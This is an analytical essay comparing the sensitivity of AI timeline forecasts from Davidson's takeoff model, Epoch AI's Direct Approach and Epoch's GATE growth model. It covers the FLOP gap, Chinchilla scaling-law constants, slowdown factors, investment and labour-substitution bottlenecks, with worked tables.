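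Thinking time matters much more for the date than its place in the takeoff ranking suggests. Schneider-Joseph reviewed a version that left it out and urged Davidson to include it because the results were so sensitive to it. The published median of 2043 includes it.

Software progress matters this much because Davidson kept to Cotra's cautious approach and assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements suggest one to two years. Faster growth in training budgets accounts for another two years of the difference from Cotra's forecast.

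Davidson also compares the two models at three levels of the requirement. The column for the 20% threshold follows from his figures.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | 20% threshold (FLOP) | Cotra's framework | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 10^30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 10^32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 10^33 | 2062 | 2050 |

A millionfold increase in the requirement delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. Most of the difference is at the high end, where going from 10^36 to 10^39 adds 12 years in her framework and 6 in his. Davidson's model includes feedback from AI, which makes a high requirement less of an obstacle.

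This resilience comes partly from how Davidson paired the inputs, though. He gives higher requirements wider gaps, so when the requirement rises a thousandfold, from 10^36 to 10^39, the threshold for 20% automation rises only tenfold. If he had kept the gap at four orders of magnitude, useful AI would have arrived later and the forecast date would have been delayed further. Davidson thinks that avoiding full automation until after 2060 would probably take both a high requirement and a narrow gap.

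### Why a wider gap can mean an earlier date

In Davidson's model, a wider gap between the requirements for 20% automation and full automation usually brings full automation sooner. With the requirement for full automation fixed, a wider gap means a lower threshold for 20% automation, so AI starts helping with research earlier.

A simplified version of the model assumes that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then grows 2.5 times as fast, which is roughly the average speed-up Davidson finds. In the first case, the requirement is 12 orders of magnitude above today's largest training run. In the second, today's AI already automates 5% of tasks and the other thresholds are spaced as in Davidson's code, so a wider gap moves the requirement further away.

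| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Length of takeoff | Years to full automation, requirement fixed | Years to full automation, today's automation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 years | 21.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 years | 19.2 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 4.8 years | 16.8 | 9.1 |

Widening the gap from two to six orders of magnitude lengthens takeoff, but its effect on the date of full automation depends on what is held fixed. Full automation comes almost five years earlier if the requirement for it is fixed, and six years later if today's level of automation is fixed instead.

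Which case applies depends on what the forecaster has learned. The first applies if we find out that easy tasks need less computation than we thought, while our view of the hardest tasks stays the same. The second applies if we see what AI can do today and then realise that the last tasks are much harder than the first ones. Forecasters who start from the observed performance of current systems will usually be closer to the second case, because that performance is better evidence about the easy tasks than about the hard ones.

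Davidson concludes that, holding the requirement fixed, slower takeoff means earlier arrival. This also depends on the other inputs staying the same, and they may not. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate could also make AI a poorer substitute for the people who still do them. If the gap widens from 10^4 to 10^7 while ρ falls from −0.5 to −1.25, automating half of all tasks can raise output at most 3.5-fold, compared with 8-fold before. If extra thinking time also can't replace training, the model gives a slower takeoff and a later date, with the requirement still at 10^36.

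The reversal also makes the labels in the sensitivity analysis confusing, because a narrow gap counts as "aggressive" even when it delays arrival. Schneider-Joseph advised Davidson to point this out wherever it comes up, including on the website, and the published summary includes this caveat in its footnotes.

### How good is the evidence for a gap of four orders?

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson ranks the gap second, after the requirement, among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. He describes his research into it as "fairly shallow". He combines several kinds of evidence to reach a best guess of four orders of magnitude, and considers anything from one to eight possible.

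One kind of evidence is how much the difficulty of tasks varies for AI. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT-style language models on a range of benchmarks and found that the first benchmark would pass 90% with about four orders of magnitude less training computation than the last. Davidson subtracts one order of magnitude because newer training methods scale better, then adds two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do, for a total of five. Another kind of evidence is how quickly AI improves at a single task. In the board game Go, getting from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world takes only about four to nine doublings of training computation, or one to three orders of magnitude.

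Davidson also uses the relationship between brain size and IQ. The studies he read suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such increases, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute grows with the square of model size, a tenfold increase in size implies a gap of two orders of magnitude in compute. He calls a version of this calculation a heroic extrapolation.

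Practical problems also suggest a smaller gap. If fitting AI into half of someone's job is almost as hard as replacing the whole job, partial automation may not begin until full automation is close.

Schneider-Joseph thinks some of this evidence addresses the wrong question. The gap is the difference in training between the easiest useful task and the hardest, so it depends on how much difficulty varies across the whole economy. Progress within one task is weak evidence of that variation. For example, AI went through the entire human range in Go when it had barely started on many other kinds of work. He suggests thinking of tasks as a landscape where height is difficulty for AI and area is economic value. AI capability is a rising tide, and the gap is the height between the shore and the highest peak.

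His other main objection is that Davidson averages estimates even though several of them are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four, but averaging gives three. Separate sources of difficulty may also add up. The StarCraft system AlphaStar and the early language model GPT-1 were about the same size, but AlphaStar took about four orders of magnitude more computation to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and language tasks already span four orders, the whole range could exceed eight.

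Davidson adopted the landscape picture and credits Schneider-Joseph for it. He also accepts that evidence from Go and from brain sizes understates the gap, because some tasks are much easier for AI than others, relative to people. But his best guess for the gap is still four orders of magnitude.

The objection to averaging seems right, and it suggests that a gap of four orders of magnitude is too small. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be at most nine orders, because Davidson thinks AI would need at least 10^27 FLOP to do 20% of tasks. In the simplified model above, with the requirement fixed, a gap of eight orders doubles the length of takeoff to 6.4 years and makes full automation arrive almost five years earlier. So if the objection is correct and the requirement is about right, Davidson's date for full automation is too late.

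### How the spacing of tasks affects the result

The code uses the gap to set the automation thresholds below 20% as well as those above, so the range from no automation to full automation is always 1.5 times as wide as the gap. If a forecaster changes the gap only because they have changed their mind about the hardest tasks, the model's assumptions about the easiest tasks change too.

Suppose someone decides that full automation needs 10^39 FLOP, perhaps because the last tasks require long and expensive training by trial and error, and leaves the threshold for 20% at 10^32. They have to raise the gap to seven orders, which changes the other thresholds as follows:

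| Share of tasks automated | Default | Harder final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| Automation begins | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

Raising the computation needed for the hardest tasks has lowered it for the easiest, so AI reaches 6% automation with less computation and investors wake up about 2.5 years sooner. Wake-up can come earlier even when both of the main thresholds rise. For example, raising the requirement from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and widening the gap from two to five orders of magnitude roughly triples the computation needed for 20% automation, but still brings wake-up forward.

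An alternative is to tie the thresholds below 20% to the 20% threshold alone. Harder final tasks then no longer affect the date of wake-up, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

The spacing makes more difference in the opposite scenario, where a new method takes AI from 20% to 100% automation with almost no extra computation. If the requirement falls to 10^32 and the gap to nearly nothing, the original code puts all the thresholds at about 10^32. AI then contributes nothing until it can do everything, so wake-up comes three years later and full automation arrives only a little over a year earlier. With the alternative spacing, full automation arrives 3.4 years earlier. A forecaster who expects a breakthrough like this would get a misleadingly small change from the gap setting on the website.

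Davidson links the two ends of the range because, if hard tasks turn out to be bunched together, easy ones probably are too. That is a reasonable starting assumption. But he also thinks that going from about 1% to 20% automation should take at least roughly as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%, and the default thresholds make it only about half as many. Changing the thresholds to match his view would let AI start contributing earlier and would probably bring the date forward.

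Schneider-Joseph questions another structural assumption, that better algorithms multiply the value of computation by the same factor at every scale. He cites a comparison in which extra computation reduced error faster for transformers, the networks behind modern language models, than for LSTMs, an older design. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Scaling from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would make that advantage about 150 times larger than a fixed multiplier implies, and three such improvements would together add a factor of several million.

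Extrapolating one comparison over twelve orders of magnitude is questionable, but a factor of 150 (2.2 orders of magnitude) would bring full automation forward by more than four years, at about two years per order. That is about as large as the effect of the thinking-time assumption. A sensitivity test that varies only the model's existing inputs would not show this effect.

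## Which inputs move Epoch's Direct Approach?

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives the training requirement from measurements of language models rather than from comparisons with the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, wanted an estimate that experiments could test. They object that Cotra's requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and that her model predicts no earlier milestones that could be used to check it.

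### From prediction error to a training requirement

A language model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated A, B, α, β and E from their data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model became, because human writing is never fully predictable. The equation is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model DeepMind built using it.

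The gap L − E measures how much the model's writing differs statistically from a human's. Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and keeps track of the odds that a machine wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows how likely the human and the machine each are to produce every token, gains L − E of evidence per token on average. Real judges miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide this evidence by a "slowdown factor". Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives a compact version of their result:

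k ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − E)

Here s is the slowdown factor, and k is the number of tokens the judge has to read, on average, to reach odds of ten to one (ln 10 is about 2.3). Halving the gap doubles k. Barnett and Besiroglu then assume that indistinguishability implies competence, so that if an expert can read a whole scientific paper and still can't tell that a model wrote it, the model is at least as good at that work as the scientists it imitates.

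Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With the best split between parameters and data for a given amount of training computation, C, the scaling law becomes

L − E ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

and combining the two equations gives the training requirement:

C ≈ (1070 × k / (s × ln 10))^6.5

Epoch AI polled its staff for values of k and s. The middle of their range for k is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four average papers, and their median for s is 53. With these values, the judge needs 21,000 tokens when the gap is 53 × 2.3 / 21,000, or 0.0058. Dividing 1070 by 0.0058 gives about 184,000, and raising that to the power of 6.5 gives a requirement of about 10^34 FLOP. For comparison, Liu estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a gap of 0.14.

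The Direct Approach's results depend largely on its exponent of 6.5, which relates the required length to training compute. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90, and a tenfold increase adds 6.5 orders of magnitude. If Epoch AI had chosen the length of one average paper (5,600 tokens), the requirement would be almost four orders of magnitude lower. Raising the judge's standard of proof to odds of a hundred to one doubles the text the judge must read, so a model can go undetected for 21,000 tokens with about a ninetieth of the training compute.

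The formula also shows that k and s matter only through their ratio. Liu's main example uses a 4,000-word paper and a slowdown factor of 10, both far below Epoch AI's middle values, and still gives about 4 × 10^34 FLOP.

### Published sensitivity results

Two studies test the model by changing its inputs. *Now THIS is forecasting*, published in May 2024 by the research group Convergence Analysis, varies the required length, the slowdown factor and the scaling law. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces Epoch AI's figures for algorithmic progress and spending with forecasts from a 2022 tournament.

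| Change | Effect on the requirement (orders of magnitude) | Default median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | +2.5 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2–5 | +8 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Required output ten times longer | +6.5 | 2033 | 2057 |
| Corrected scaling-law constants | −2 | 2054 | 2044 |
| Tournament experts' growth forecasts | None | 2036 | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters' growth forecasts | None | 2036 | 2065 |

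The first three effects on the requirement follow from the formula above, using the middle of each range. The shifts are more informative than the dates because the defaults differ. They differ because Epoch AI kept revising the model, whose published median is now 2029, and because Convergence Analysis tested the scaling law in a separate version of the code.

### How long must the output be, and how good is the judge?

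The delay grows faster than the number of orders of magnitude added to the compute requirement. Adding 2.5 orders of magnitude delays the forecast arrival by 6 years, adding 6.5 delays it by 24 years, and adding 8 delays it by 43 years. This is because, as in Cotra's model, growth in effective compute slows before it reaches the higher requirements.

Changing these two inputs cannot make the forecast much earlier. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce this way was 2025, because the model takes into account that training runs of about 10^25 FLOP have not produced transformative AI.

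A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the blog post that introduced the approach, estimated from ChatGPT's writing that the slowdown factor was between 25 and 75. Using his estimate moved the median forecast only from about 2041 to 2042. This is weak evidence that the forecast is insensitive to the slowdown factor, because the middle of his range, about 43 on a log scale, is close to Epoch AI's default of 53.

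There is some evidence that the default slowdown factor is too high. Liu used results from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60–70% of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens. Comparing their performance with what an ideal judge could extract from GPT-4's output gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. A factor of 10 raises the requirement by 4.7 orders of magnitude, and interpolating between the results in the table moves the median from 2033 to around 2050.

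This estimate is rough, since some of the bots ran on other models, and casual players reading chat messages are a poor stand-in for experts reading papers. If the other models were weaker than GPT-4, players missed more evidence than Liu assumes and the true factor is higher. Trained experts would probably miss less, which would make the factor lower. But the estimate is based on observed behaviour, while Epoch AI calls its own figure perhaps the most subjective in the model.

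The Direct Approach replaces the brain comparison with a scaling law, but the compute requirement remains almost as uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% ranges for k and s each cover about two orders of magnitude. If the two are independent, the formula gives the requirement an 80% range of about 18 orders of magnitude, before any later adjustments. That is hardly narrower than the range Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's work. They argue more convincingly that experiments could narrow the range, for example by measuring how quickly trained volunteers recognise machine-written text.

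### What the Chinchilla replication changed

Epoch AI's researchers later found that DeepMind had estimated the scaling law's constants badly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results of 245 training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, excluded five outliers and refitted the equation.

| Constant | DeepMind's estimate | Replication |
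|---|---|---|
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Requirement in the worked example | 10^34 FLOP | 6 × 10^31 FLOP |

DeepMind's fitting procedure stopped too early because the researchers averaged the errors across training runs instead of adding them. They also rounded the published constants enough to bias predictions. The published equation implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model the size of Chinchilla, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected equation gives about 20.

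The last row of the table comes from running the earlier calculation with each set of constants. With the higher data exponent, loss falls faster as training grows, so the requirement drops by a little over two orders of magnitude. The higher exponent also makes the model less sensitive to its other inputs. A tenfold increase in the required length now adds 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5.

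When Convergence Analysis made the same change in Epoch AI's code, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The probability of arrival by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The headline forecast would probably move by only a couple of years, because it starts with a lower requirement and faster growth. Epoch AI does not seem to have made the change in that forecast, since the published model still lists DeepMind's constants and its change log ends in March 2024, a month before the replication appeared.

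The new constants are also uncertain. Adding the five outliers back raises the data exponent to 0.45, which lowers the requirement in the worked example by a further factor of more than 10. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that this problem is general. They took four sets of training results, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training run in each set, the computation needed for a given loss differed between these curves by factors of 14 to 146.

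Some of that disagreement arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. The Direct Approach also extrapolates much further than 300-fold. DeepMind's runs used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^34 FLOP is over eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. To meet that requirement, a model's loss has to come within 0.006 of the irreducible loss, which Besiroglu and colleagues could estimate only to within about 0.03.

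*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and concludes that Chinchilla's guidance on how to divide a training budget between parameters and data is robust. The forecast depends instead on how much computation it takes to reach a very low loss, which is much harder to estimate.

### Algorithmic progress and investment

Hadshar's inputs come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 80 forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters") and 89 experts made predictions until October 2022.

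| Input or result | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Probability of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Hadshar found that growth in spending made the largest difference to the date, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected training budgets to grow by about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.2 in Epoch AI's default.

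Their forecasts look too low in hindsight. The $35 million figure was a median forecast for 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its own range for spending growth to 146–246% a year, after switching from the trend for the largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. The middle of the new range is nearly half an order of magnitude a year. This revision probably explains much of the difference between Hadshar's starting date of 2036 and the current date of 2029, although Epoch AI also changed other inputs and fixed errors in the code.

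The requirement in Liu's essay, 4 × 10^34 FLOP, is close to Epoch AI's, but Liu holds algorithms and the price of computation fixed. The training run would then cost 200 years of world output. Even if humanity spent half of a steadily growing world economy on it, the run would not finish until 2133. Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT. Epoch AI gets 2029 from a similar requirement mainly because spending, algorithms and hardware together add about one order of magnitude a year.

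Disagreements about growth explain only part of the tournament forecasters' scepticism. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when organisers asked those forecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Most of their scepticism must therefore concern something Hadshar left unchanged, such as the training requirement or the assumption that AI meeting it would transform the economy. The survey question set a high bar for transformation, requiring world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year.

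### What does the median of an upper bound mean?

Barnett and Besiroglu present the requirement as an upper bound. A model must be able to do science if nobody can tell it from a scientist, but it could also do science well without writing like one, just as a program can play excellent Go in a recognisably inhuman style. AI might also transform the economy other than through science. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) therefore describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed, conditional mainly on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

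If the upper bound and the growth assumptions are correct, transformative AI is at least 50% likely by the Direct Approach's median date, so the true median could be much earlier. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* puts the hard upper bound at about 10^40 FLOP and the central estimate at least five orders of magnitude lower, between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP.

In July 2023, Epoch AI adjusted the model to bring its output closer to a central estimate. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. In the worked example, this lowers the requirement from 10^34 to about 10^31.4 FLOP. At one order of magnitude a year, the date moves forward by at least two and a half years, and by more if spending reaches its ceiling first. Epoch AI's reason for lowering the requirement is that more efficient methods than imitation may turn up. It thinks the bound is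 probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but it doesn't explain how it chose 5/7. The published median of 2029 therefore depends partly on a judgement about how loose the bound is.

The bound could also be too low. Commenters on the original post pointed out that important papers go beyond anything in the training data, and that most science requires experiments as well as text. The post's author largely agreed. He was trying to predict when language models could reason reliably over long texts, and he called the further assumption that transformative AI would follow "questionable". If that assumption fails, a model could meet the requirement without being transformative, and the median would be too early.

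The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, but Epoch AI warns that this is not its researchers' overall view. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one of those researchers argues for a 47% chance by 2043.

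## Which inputs move Epoch's GATE model of automation and growth?

GATE's hypothetical planner knows how automation will unfold and sets AI spending accordingly, so changing almost any other input changes spending as well.

Epoch AI names four inputs as the most important in its experience: the training requirement for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. It does not rank them or quantify their importance. It promises a sensitivity analysis, but neither the documentation nor the paper contains one. The published runs test only a few changes and report growth and investment instead of dates, so most of a ranking has to be worked out from the equations.

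### The three parts of the model

The first part turns money into effective compute, which is the yearly output of the world's AI chips multiplied by software efficiency, S. *GATE* uses the research equation introduced earlier, with an extra factor for a limit on how good algorithms can get:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (1 − log S / log S_max)

As before, λ is how strongly progress responds to research spending, and φ is how quickly improvements get harder to find. S starts at 1 in 2025, and its default limit, S_max, is 10^4. The extra factor falls to one half when algorithms are 100 times better and to zero at the limit. Hardware efficiency, the computation a dollar buys, follows the same equation with its own parameter values.

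About 30% of the chips wear out each year, and adding new ones quickly is expensive:

cost of new chips = P × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a)

P is what the existing stock would cost at current prices, and x is the number of new chips as a multiple of that stock. By default, a is 2 years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory, and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. Doubling the stock in one year costs ten times the normal price of the added chips, and tripling it costs 39 times.

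The second part gives the share of tasks that AI can do, f:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

C_full is the training requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP by default, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated in 2025, which Epoch AI sets at 10%. C is the effective compute in the largest training run, multiplied by about 300 because running an AI for longer can make up for some missing training. The automated share stays at f₀ until C passes C_start, then rises linearly with the logarithm of C. The number of AI workers on a task is the computation assigned to it divided by what one worker needs, which ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

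The third part is the economy:

Y = A × L^(1−α) × K^α

L = [average over all tasks of (h + n)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital, α is 0.35, and A is productivity, which the model holds constant. L combines the work done on every task, where h and n are the numbers of people and AI workers on a task. As in Davidson's model, ρ is negative and measures substitutability between tasks. An optional term for land and natural resources is off by default.

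The planner chooses investment to maximise welfare, which is the total over all future years of

e^(−(β − p) × t) × [c^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, t is the number of years from now, p is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A higher η makes it less attractive to give up consumption today for a much richer future.

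### The requirement and the shape of the curve

Epoch AI sets C_start indirectly, through the FLOP gap fraction. Automation rises over the last part of the distance between today's largest training run and the requirement, and the fraction is that part's share of the whole distance. The default is 0.55. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement, so automation rises over the last 5.9 orders. Davidson measures the gap from 20% automation, which would make it 5.3 orders here, compared with his figure of four.

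The next table shows how many orders of magnitude the largest training run must grow to reach each stage. The figures follow from the equations and assume that AI uses as much thinking time as the model allows, which lowers each figure by 2.5 orders of magnitude. The requirement and the gap fraction are set to the ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

| Setting | Automation starts to rise | Half of tasks | All tasks |
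|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.4 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Requirement of 10^33 FLOP | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Requirement of 10^41 FLOP | 4.4 | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| Gap fraction of 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Gap fraction of 0.8 | Already rising | 3.5 | 8.3 |

Varying the requirement shifts the compute threshold for every milestone, by eight orders of magnitude for full automation. Varying the gap fraction shifts the threshold for half automation by 2.4 orders of magnitude but has no direct effect on full automation. It can affect the date of full automation only by changing how much the economy produces and invests before then. AI does not do research directly in GATE, so the gap fraction should matter less for that date than it does in Davidson's model.

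The default run also starts with a large jump. Epoch AI assumes that the chips available for running AI in 2025 could perform about 10^28 FLOP a year, 200 times as much as the largest training run used. The planner can therefore cover most of the first 2.4 orders of magnitude by switching existing chips to training. This probably explains much of why growth takes off so early in the published runs.

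"All tasks" means that AI can do every task, whether or not it actually does. An AI that relies on the maximum thinking time needs 10^5 times as much computation to run. On the hardest task, one such AI worker would use 10^29 FLOP a year, ten times the world's total supply in 2025.

A sensitivity test would also miss a constraint that the model leaves out, the time it takes to move data between chips. Epoch AI's paper cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that this could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. With the default settings, full automation takes a run of 10^34 effective FLOP. Even if algorithmic efficiency reached its maximum gain of 10^4, that run would take 10^30 physical FLOP, which is well inside that range.

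The two research returns are harder to assess because the published defaults differ. The documentation lists returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, while the exponents in the paper give 1.8 and 0.44. The paper's figures are lower because they account for Epoch AI's assumption that 1% more spending produces only about 0.35% more research effort. With λ at 0.14, software returns of 1.25 imply a φ of 0.11, while the paper sets it at 0.32. Once algorithms are 100 times better, software would improve about 2.6 times as fast with the documentation's figures as with the paper's, at the same level of spending.

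### What the published runs found

Most of the comparative results come from Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They compare the default run with versions that include up to three add-ons, each meant to make the model less aggressive:

- An R&D wedge represents companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research. At the setting they use, the planner counts only a tenth of each dollar spent on research.
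- Investor uncertainty gives the planner a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will go all the way.
- Labour frictions stop workers from moving to another task when AI takes over theirs.

| Run | Published result |
|---|---|
| Default | AI investment of 24% of world output in 2025, and growth of 23% in 2027 |
| Default, at 30% automation | Growth may exceed 20% a year |
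| Default, at 50–70% automation | Growth exceeds 30% a year |
| R&D wedge | Investment in 2025 barely changes |
| R&D wedge and uncertainty | Investment in 2025 falls to about 15% of world output |
| All three add-ons | Growth of 12% at 40% automation, and above 30% around full automation |
| Tasks much harder to substitute | Growth usually still accelerates sharply (no figures given) |

Epoch gives no date for full automation for any of these runs. The launch post for *GATE* says only that the world could automate most tasks within two decades, even if returns to research are modest.

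Potlogea and Ho consider growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. They treat the model as a guide to how automation works, and they conclude mainly that growth accelerates more easily than they had expected. Epoch AI also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and advises users to check odd results by changing the inputs slightly. The model has more than forty parameters, plus add-ons that Epoch AI calls especially unstable, so small differences between runs may be numerical errors.

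### Why bottlenecks do so little to growth

Many economists, going back to William Baumol, think the tasks that are hard to automate determine how much the rest are worth. If AI makes software almost free but nursing still takes as many nurses as before, the number of nurses limits output. GATE includes this effect through ρ, and Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how weak it was.

The equation for combined labour, L, shows why. When AI workers are so plentiful that only the remaining human tasks limit output, and people can move freely between tasks, L is [1/(1 − f)]^(1 − 1/ρ) times its value without AI. This is the same upper limit as in Davidson's model. If nobody can move, the exponent is only −1/ρ. The table shows the multiples for the default ρ of −0.65 and for −5, the strongest bottleneck in Epoch AI's range.

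| Share automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stuck | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 16 | 1.58 |

Suppose it takes four years to go from 30% to 50% automation. With the default ρ and mobile workers, the limit on labour rises by 24% a year, and output can keep pace if capital grows as fast. If workers cannot move, the limit rises by 14% a year. This gap of 10 percentage points is close to the difference between the default run and the run with all three add-ons, so labour frictions may account for much of that difference. The planner is no longer uncertain by 40% automation, because AI has passed the 30% mark. Epoch AI's paper describes labour reallocation as typically having a modest effect on output growth, but it does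 not report the runs behind that judgement.

Strong bottlenecks alone still allow growth of about 11% a year in this example, but combined with immobile workers they limit it to 2%. Potlogea and Ho do not report a run with this combination, which is the one most likely to overturn their conclusion.

The right value of ρ is also hard to determine. Epoch AI bases its default on a study of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks holding ρ constant is the bigger problem. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later manage or replace that professional, and he suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would not hold under such changes.

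If a fifth of tasks can never be automated, combined labour can still grow up to 59-fold with the default ρ, compared with 7-fold when ρ is −5. Epoch AI says the path up to the maximum looks similar as long as AI can eventually do a large enough share of tasks.

Substitutability (ρ) affects growth much more than it affects the date of full automation. Full automation requires the same amount of compute for any ρ. A more negative ρ delays it only by leaving less output to invest and making partial automation less profitable. These indirect effects appear small in the next calculation.

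### How much does extra investment speed things up?

When spending is fixed in advance, a lower training requirement brings automation forward only because less compute is needed. In GATE, it also brings the rewards closer, so the planner invests more now and automation arrives even sooner. Anything else that makes automation look closer or more valuable has the same effect. Even the discount rate and people's attitude to future consumption affect the date, although neither is a property of AI.

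The planner's beliefs about how much AI can automate also affect the results through investment. Suppose the planner sees a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do them all. Once automation passes half, the first possibility is ruled out, and by the paper's rule the other two rise to 60% and 40%. Investment should then jump, even though the technology has not changed.

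The cost equation limits how much this can matter. When the stock of chips is growing fast, costs rise with nearly the fourth power of the number of new chips, so spending ten times as much buys less than twice as many. A rough calculation illustrates the effect over three years, starting from Epoch AI's default stock of chips. It assumes that hardware improves by 27.5% a year and that yearly spending stays constant and goes entirely on chips.

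| Yearly spending | Cost exponent χ | Growth in the stock of chips over three years |
|---|---|---|
| $25 trillion | 4 | 82-fold |
| $15.6 trillion | 4 | 63-fold |
| $0.41 trillion | 4 | 9-fold |
| $25 trillion | 3 | 272-fold |
| $25 trillion | 5 | 35-fold |

The first two rows correspond to the planner's investment with and without full confidence in automation. Uncertainty about automation cuts investment by more than a third but reduces the stock of chips by only 0.1 orders of magnitude. Moving the cost exponent across Epoch AI's range makes a difference of 0.9 orders of magnitude. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement, which spans eight orders of magnitude.

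Research spending is no more powerful. With λ at 0.14, ten times as much spending makes algorithms improve only 38% faster. In GATE as it stands, taxes, subsidies and other distortions would have to change investment by a very large factor to have a large effect on timelines, though Golub expects that they could have such an effect.

The investment response changes the ranking, mostly by giving some influence to economic inputs that have none in a model like Cotra's. It also strengthens the effect of the requirement. Over three years, each tenfold increase in spending adds about half an order of magnitude of compute. If news that the requirement is ten times lower led to ten times the spending, the lower requirement would be equivalent to about 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute instead of one.

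### Twenty-five trillion dollars

In GATE's default run, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. Actual investment was far lower. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had capital spending of $410 billion in 2025 and planned $725 billion for 2026. GATE's figure is about 60 times their 2025 total, though that total leaves out other companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI.

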